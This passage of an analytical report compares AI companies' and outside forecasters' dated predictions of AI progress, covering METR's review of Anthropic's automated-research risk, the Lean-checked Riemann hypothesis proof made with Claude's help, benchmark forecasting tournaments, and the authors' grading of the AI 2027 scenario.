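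METR and Anthropic also disagreed about what the numbers meant for Anthropic's commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, Anthropic was slow to recognise an acceleration it had publicly anticipated since June.

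### The mathematical results of unreleased models

Mathematics provides the most striking examples of what unreleased models could do, but the claims differ greatly in how well anyone has checked them.

The Riemann hypothesis is by far the best verified. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for *s* greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they could be.

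On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude's help. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof is far too long for a person to check. A small program called a kernel checks it instead, accepting a step only if it follows from the axioms and from what has already been proved.

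A Lean proof can mislead if the code states an easier theorem than its author claims or relies on an extra assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) ruled out both a day later. Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written proof-checking kernels accepted the result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

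The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), so the listing does not indicate a flaw in the proof. The checked proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, but not every wider version proposed.

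The Lean communities certified the theorem, but nobody has independently verified how much of the proof was Claude's. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. He also admitted that he had not yet mastered all of the mathematics, Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported. He could hardly have supplied all of a proof he didn't fully understand, so Claude's share was probably large.

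In this case, the company also published its expectation before the event, which is rare. In August, three months before the proof, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the company did not then expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof.

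Anthropic may still have been right about those methods. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that Alpöge worked on the proof for six weeks, so he probably began around early October. He may therefore have used a different approach, a newer model or both. The August statement suggests that Anthropic had no proof in sight, but it wasn't a forecast that none would come.

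OpenAI's claim to have solved another of the Clay Institute's problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, is less secure because mathematicians have not fully vetted the proof, though it appears correct to them. The result is also harder to interpret as a jump in ability, because OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents, and it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that OpenAI had followed the same route as he and Alpöge, who had been using AI tools from both companies. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its models, which the company strongly denies.

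In October, OpenAI published hundreds more solutions, which mathematicians may need a long time to confirm. Even if all of them are correct, they will be weak evidence about the pace of AI research. A program can check a formal proof, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. A model gets no such clear signal when it decides which experiment would improve the next model or what an ambiguous result means. AISI's leaders listed the inability to interpret ambiguous results among the things that might slow the automation of research.

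### Why colleagues disagree

Access to unreleased models is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. The case for a lasting acceleration at Anthropic depended on models that most people had never used. In October, staff reported twice the productivity with the best internal model that they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR's researchers changed their minds after they got access. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and METR says that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Employees who see the latest results have probably made a similar shift that their colleagues haven't.

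People who saw the same data still disagreed, so differences in access to data can't explain all of the disagreement. NDTV reported that members of METR's team disagreed with each other, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained unsure how to combine the evidence.

Employees also judge the models by the work they know best, and in Anthropic's 2025 study, use of Claude varied widely by task. Staff used it most for finding errors and understanding existing code. Over six months, the share using it daily rose from 14% to 37% for building new features, and from 1% to 10% for design and planning. An engineer who mostly builds features would have had a very different experience of the same model from a colleague who mostly plans projects. The study describes an earlier generation of models, and the gap may have narrowed by 2026. In Anthropic's tests of research sessions, its best model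 chose a better next step than the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news.

People's earlier beliefs also affected how they reacted, although the evidence for this comes mainly from outside the companies. The published findings alarmed many people, but Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly because he already expected roughly what METR found. Coxon's remark that progress was on track suggests that the same was true of insiders. Someone who had taken the June essays literally had less reason to be shocked in November than a colleague who had dismissed them as marketing.

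An employee's role plausibly shapes their opinion, since safety staff spend their days looking for ways a model might go wrong, and several of the starkest warnings came from them. But a few outspoken people don't show that safety staff as a group expected faster progress than their colleagues. Anthropic's internal surveys of how much AI helped each team could test this. METR saw those surveys, but the published findings don't compare responses by role.

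Least is known about the employees who stay silent. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public but express fear in private, and dozens of people in the industry publicly backed him. The researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that automation might soon reduce employees' bargaining power, which would give worried staff a reason to speak while they still have influence. Employees who hold shares, or who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after raising concerns, have reasons to keep quiet. Nobody has published a survey asking a random sample of staff what they had expected, so the balance of opinion inside these companies is still unknown.

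## What outside forecasters expected over the same years

Since 2021, hundreds of people outside the companies have made dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress. Their record is a baseline for judging insiders. If an event surprised everyone, a company's failure to predict it is weak evidence about that company. If only insiders expected it, the difference shows how much their private information helped. And if people without access to a company's models forecast it, the company can hardly claim that nobody could have known.

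### Language models beat the forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
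|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, as Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote in 2023 in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. But progress on the altered images was slower than forecast.

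The size of the forecasters' error on MATH depended partly on luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day of the deadline. If Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Minerva's developers presumably knew its score before they published it, so for a short time they had information that would have been very useful in the contest.

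Steinhardt entered the second round himself, and both results fell comfortably within his range. The Hypermind crowd did worse. In the summer of 2022, its median forecast for the best MMLU score a year later was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Public forecasts can also lack input from people who already know the result. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), one participant said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. Another commenter wished they had taken part, for the sake of accuracy, and a third replied that this would have betrayed OpenAI's confidence.

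For the broader Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on all kinds of questions. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By the time FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions had known outcomes, and four of those concerned what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, with the surprisal in brackets.

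| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano had given in his argument with Yudkowsky. The experts considered the gold almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four questions, so the four errors in the table may reflect a single mistake.

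AI researchers surveyed in those years underestimated progress in some areas and overestimated it in others. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked them when AI would reach various milestones. Language and programming then advanced faster than they had predicted, while robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly. She repeated the survey in mid-2022, and within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do things the researchers had expected to take years, such as writing a school history essay. A 2023 review from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, cites an analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress before the boom in language models.

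### In 2025 forecasters got the benchmarks mostly right

At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year, and 421 people answered. Nearly three-quarters of them reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

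| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
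| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the forecasts were nearly exact, but that is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and anyone who answered after seeing those scores had much less of the year's progress left to predict. The median forecast was about 16 points above o3's score on each benchmark. The actual gains over o3 were almost 17 points on FrontierMath and only 9 on SWE-bench Verified.

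Respondents' largest benchmark error was on hacking, more than a year before Claude Mythos Preview. They expected the Cybench score to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found that many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were predicting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

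Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They gave a 60% chance that its rating for hacking would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that its rating for autonomy would do the same, and both did.

The survey's least accurate forecasts were for revenue. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple from a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. Even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, that growth would have given at most $19.2 billion. As OpenAI's staff had found with ChatGPT, demand was harder to predict than what the models could do. Company insiders had an advantage in forecasting revenue because they could see their own sales every month.

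People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than people who expected them later. Several members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, lost points by predicting faster progress than occurred. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of them did worst on RE-Bench and a third on SWE-bench Verified for this reason.

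### The 2026 forecast of task length

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In spring 2026 it asked how long a software task a model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year.

The measurements come from METR, which pays skilled people to do the tasks in its collection and records how long they take. For each AI model, it fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 80% is the model's 80% time horizon. A horizon of three hours means that the model should succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person three hours, not that the model works for three hours.

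The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it opened, the best published task length was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the medians. The third column shows how quickly task length would have to double to reach those medians.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Year a model reaches 8 hours |
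|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The experts had in effect predicted a doubling every seven months, but AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024. At that rate, there was time for two doublings between the opening of the survey and the end of the year, which would have given 6 hours.

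On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This was still below the experts' median forecast, so it did not prove them wrong. But for that forecast to be exactly right, the next doubling would have to take nearly five years. Even at the panel's own pace of one doubling every seven months, the best model would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December.

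The panel partly misjudged what models could already do. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 13 days before the survey opened, and its staff had been using an early version for eight weeks. Anthropic's staff could have known that the 1.5-hour baseline was out of date, whereas panelists had only the announcement and outside test results. So the low medians don't necessarily mean that panelists expected progress to slow down.

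As of August, METR had added no newer model to its tracker. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The panel's baseline came from the old tasks, so the May result is the most directly comparable with its forecast.

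The new tasks also reveal a weakness in research judgement that the old ones could not. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated the length of tasks models could complete but been about right on their research judgement. This fits Naam's objection to benchmark forecasts.

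Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to the years when models were crossing the easy stretch would overestimate later progress. The panel's range of 1.5 to 3.5 hours lies above that stretch, so the easy stretch doesn't explain why the models beat the forecast so early.

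The panel has underestimated progress before. In late 2025 its median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the score represented 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

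The miss may prove larger in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge announced his proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so a solution in the first year had a surprisal of about 4 bits. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have put even less of their 60% on that first year.

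### Forecasts by people with partial access

METR's staff work outside the AI companies but have more information than ordinary outsiders, because they run the tests, sometimes see results before publication, and know how well their tasks can measure a strong model. A METR employee who posts as Nikola published a rough poll of colleagues, probably in late 2025, judging by the models readers discussed in the replies. The poll asked how long the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, would be at the end of 2026. On average, respondents gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. One question had ten respondents and the other twelve, and about half were technical researchers.

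The longest horizon METR had published at that point was apparently 2 hours and 42 minutes. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached roughly 10 hours by the end of 2026, so the staff expected a horizon well above the long-run trend. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker on 19 December, after testing that normally takes at least one to two weeks. Some respondents may therefore have already seen its score of almost five hours.

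In mid-December 2025, traders on the play-money site Manifold seem to have been somewhat less optimistic than METR's staff. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* implied a 15% chance of 16 hours or more, but it covered models released by the end of August, four months before the staff's deadline. If task length doubles every four months, 16 hours in December 2026 corresponds to 8 hours in August 2026, and traders gave that a 57% chance. By 1 February, after METR had published the Opus 4.5 result, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* stood at 71% for 16 hours and 23% for 32, very close to the staff's figures. Working at METR may have given the staff a couple of months' head start, although traders could also have read the staff poll.

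The staff did clearly know more about the test itself. They gave METR only about a 60% chance of being able to report a comparable figure, because it had too few tasks longer than 8 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, so those tasks could not have settled the 32-hour question.

Cotra, who works at METR, revised her forecast within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in February she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". She now guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95%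 confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

Some outsiders with partial access did not expect the speedup METR later found inside Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, compared with METR's estimate of roughly 2. Anthropic's leaders had publicly anticipated faster progress in June, which makes this the best example in these years of insiders expecting something that well-informed outsiders did not. But part of the gap arose because outsiders did not believe what the company had already told them.

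### Experts and generalists

In the 2022 tournament, experts did better on questions about AI than superforecasters, who were generalists. The experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Part of this advantage came from following the news. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters put the top of their range for MATH in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about Minerva in time.

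The experts did worse than the superforecasters on technologies for reducing carbon emissions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and carbon reduction, so their success on AI may be due as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

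In the 2026 panel, the usual difference between the groups had disappeared or reversed. Superforecasters expected slightly longer tasks than experts by the end of the year and expected the eight-hour task two years earlier. Among forecasts that assumed artificial general intelligence would arrive this century, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Since the summer of 2025, superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 had risen by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, about twice as much as the experts' rating.

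In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. FRI notes that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which suited those rules. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The people who were most accurate on the short-term questions were about as divided as everyone else over the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

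## Dated predictions by company leaders and former employees

Most outside forecasters underestimated language models. The people who run AI companies have more often overestimated them, predicting advances sooner than they came. To check how often, we need a list of predictions that was not chosen to make them look good or bad.

### Twelve predictions from inside the companies

The blogger Jessica Taylor collects AI predictions every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she quotes dozens of them and judges the ones about 2025. The table includes all eight predictions from her list that were made by a company training frontier models, or by someone working at one, and had a deadline before April 2027.

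Four more rows fill gaps in her list. Two are well-known OpenAI statements: a line from Sam Altman's January 2025 essay *Reflections*, and the company's goal of an automated research intern. None of her Google DeepMind predictions falls due before 2028, so the last two rows give the earliest predictions from its leaders. The rule excludes one failed prediction, Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, because he seems to have made it before joining OpenAI.

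| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by late November 2026 | Verdict | Room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | end of 2025 | Better than people at some tasks, worse at others | Miss | Some |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | end of 2025 | Coding agents spread, personal assistants did not | Partly right | Large |
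| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | early 2027 | Strong in mathematics, weak in research judgement | Not yet due | Large |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025 | Miss | Large |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, April 2025 | "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | October 2026 | Only Meta's own figures could settle it | Unscored | Some |
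| Elon Musk, xAI, 2025 | Superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | end of 2026 | Not so far | Probable miss | Small |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, 2025 | AI that takes "actions over infinitely long time horizons" | end of 2026 | No test could show it | Untestable | Large |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic, September 2025 | "Models will be able to autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | mid-2026 | About 12 hours at 50% success, 3 hours at 80% | Hit at 50% | Large |
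| OpenAI, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met | Hit by its own measurements | Large |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | end of 2026 | Major mathematical results | Hit, but too cautious | Small |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | | Not yet due | Large |
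| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI is "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | | Not yet due | Some |

Altman's prediction held for programmers. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown tenfold in three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Agents that book trips or order food struggled to find users. Altman had also written that agents might "materially change the output of companies", though no outcome could have proved this wrong because he wrote "may". That change is harder to see, since people were using AI for about 6% of work tasks at the end of the year.

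When Altman announced the research-intern goal, he conceded that OpenAI might fail completely. He gave a month for reaching it but no test that an outsider could apply. Outsiders can't check Zuckerberg's prediction either, because only Meta can count its code. His remark in July 2026 that agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected suggests that he had lost some confidence, but it doesn't show whether the prediction came true.

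Whether Schrittwieser's prediction came true depends on how reliable a model must be before we say it can "work for full days". If succeeding half the time is enough, he was right with months to spare, since METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours at that rate. At an 80% success rate, it could only complete tasks of about three hours.

OpenAI's November 2025 prediction is the best evidence that insiders are not always too optimistic. The company expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, and said its research progress appeared to point to this. Within a year it had published hundreds of solutions to open mathematical problems, and an Anthropic mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Google's models have begun producing proofs too. Even if many of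 OpenAI's results turn out to contain errors, the Riemann proof alone is far more than a very small discovery. OpenAI had access to its own unreleased models, yet its forecast was about two years too late for mathematics.

Hassabis was unusually clear about what he meant: an AI that could come up with something like the Riemann hypothesis, rather than prove a conjecture that people had already made. November's proof, though impressive, does not meet that standard. For more than a decade, Legg has given about 2028 as his even-odds date, so his forecast at least hasn't shifted with the industry's mood.

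Anthropic's prediction matters most because the company made it in a submission to the US government. The submission described "powerful AI" as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, using any digital tool a person can, working through tasks for days or weeks, and interacting with the physical world. In the same month, March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70% to 80% confident AI would reach a similar level in two, three or maybe four years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029. Anthropic's official date was at the early edge of that range, so by Amodei's estimate, powerful AI probably would not arrive by then.

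### When AI wrote "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made his prediction about code at the same event. He did not say whose code he meant, and whether the prediction came true depends on that. He was answering a question about jobs, so the natural reading is all professional programming, and Fortune (2025) reported it that week as "all the code produced". Ryan Greenblatt read the prediction more charitably in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) and checked it only against code at Anthropic.

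| Code counted | Share written by AI | Date of estimate | Verdict on the six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in production across the industry | 20% to 25% | autumn 2025 | Clear miss |
| Merged code at Anthropic | about 50% | October 2025 | Miss |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | closer to 90% than to 50% | October 2025 | Near-hit |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | about 90% | October 2025 | Hit, for a minority of teams |
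| Merged code at Anthropic | over 80% | May 2026 | Eight months too late |

Merged code is code that engineers have added to a shared codebase, where colleagues may use it or customers may depend on it. Greenblatt thought most people would take the prediction to mean merged code. His figures are estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. They date from a month after the deadline, which favours Amodei slightly. The industry figure is the weakest in the table because it comes from Claude, which gave the prediction an F when The Information asked for a grade.

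Amodei did not treat his prediction about AI-written code as a miss. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range that left open whether the prediction had come true. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Greenblatt objected that Amodei had corrected himself too quietly, and that journalists had understandably repeated his first answer.

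A later deadline would have helped Amodei's prediction more than a looser definition. Within a year, individual engineers were using AI to write 100% of their code. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Across the whole company, Anthropic put the share of code written by AI at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to VibeCodeHQ.

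If the share rose in a straight line from 50% in October to 80% in May, it would have passed 90% in July or August 2026. Growth usually slows as a share nears 100%, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points gives September 2026. On either assumption, Anthropic reached 90% about 16 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, rather than the three to six months he had expected. Anthropic may have reached it somewhat sooner, because "over 80%" could mean 85%.

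Greenblatt also estimated how much Amodei's wrong prediction about his own company should count against him. Someone who says "three to six months" presumably thinks the event will more likely than not happen by the sixth month, and Greenblatt put that probability at about 65%. That leaves 35% for a miss, a surprisal of 1.5 bits. Greenblatt, an outsider to the company, had expected the miss and estimated that he had beaten Amodei by a little over one bit.

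Even a correct prediction would have implied a smaller gain in productivity than many people assumed. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines of code a week and an AI adds 900, so that AI writes 90% of the code. If the extra lines are mostly scripts and charts that nobody would previously have bothered to write, each may be worth only a tenth as much as an ordinary line. The engineer's useful output would then less than double, from 100 ordinary lines to the equivalent of 190.

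METR (2026) considered this possibility in a July note about Anthropic and suggested that such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. It added that AI may use twice as much code for the same function, and that researchers may produce code with little research value because they enjoy it. These doubts also apply to another Anthropic figure, that by the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as engineers had between 2021 and 2025.

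### Kokotajlo's first scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo is probably the best-known forecaster among former employees. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. In it he anticipated training runs costing $100 million, American limits on chip exports and models that reason in chains of thought.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right," and then listed three exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened sooner, in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. Alexander is a friendly judge, since he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, though he did report the errors with their dates.

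Kokotajlo wrote the scenario before he joined OpenAI in 2022. Although people often cite its success as proof of what insiders know, it is better evidence that a careful reader of public research could foresee a good deal.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI automates the company's programming early in 2027 and then its research, and the company has superintelligence by the end of that year.

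Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland introduced *AI 2027* as a story they hoped would "rhyme with reality", so it is not quite a dated prediction. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, their rough median for the first milestone, an AI that can do all the coding work of a company's best engineers, was 2028. They can fairly point to that later date if 2027 passes quietly, though the title will be credited as a correct prediction if it doesn't.

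The scenario does contain many dated numbers, and in February 2026 the authors checked those for 2025. For each measure, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a share of the pace in the scenario. The average was about 65%, but some results were far above or below that, as the table shows. The table's last row comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

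| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

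In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that progress was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% as their working figure.

### What grading your own forecast can hide

The paper's calculations are public, and it reports low scores as well as high ones. No company leader in the first table has done as much. But the result depends partly on choices that someone else might have made differently.

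The 65% score depends on the averaging method. It comes from averaging within categories and then across them. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. That is a sensible reason, and their choice made the score worse.

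The August figure is hard to compare with the February one because the new grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which were out of date by then. These included SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen by only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Some of the improvement from 65% to 75% probably reflects faster progress, especially in revenue, but dropping one of the worst results would have raised the average even if progress had not sped up.

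The score also depends on how an error in the original publication is treated. Its graph of how long a coding task AI would be able to complete showed the wrong curve. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that curve predicted, but 104% as fast as a curve that the forecasting model actually implied. Readers in April 2025 saw only the wrong curve, so 66% is the fairer score for the public forecast, while 104% is a better measure of how good the model was.

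The largest dispute was over how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure most important to the story, which scored only 17%. A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that easier measures, such as benchmarks and data centres, had raised the average to 65% and obscured this failure. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was misleadingly low. After publishing *AI 2027*, they saw a METR experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and concluded that they had overestimated the speedup at the start of the story.

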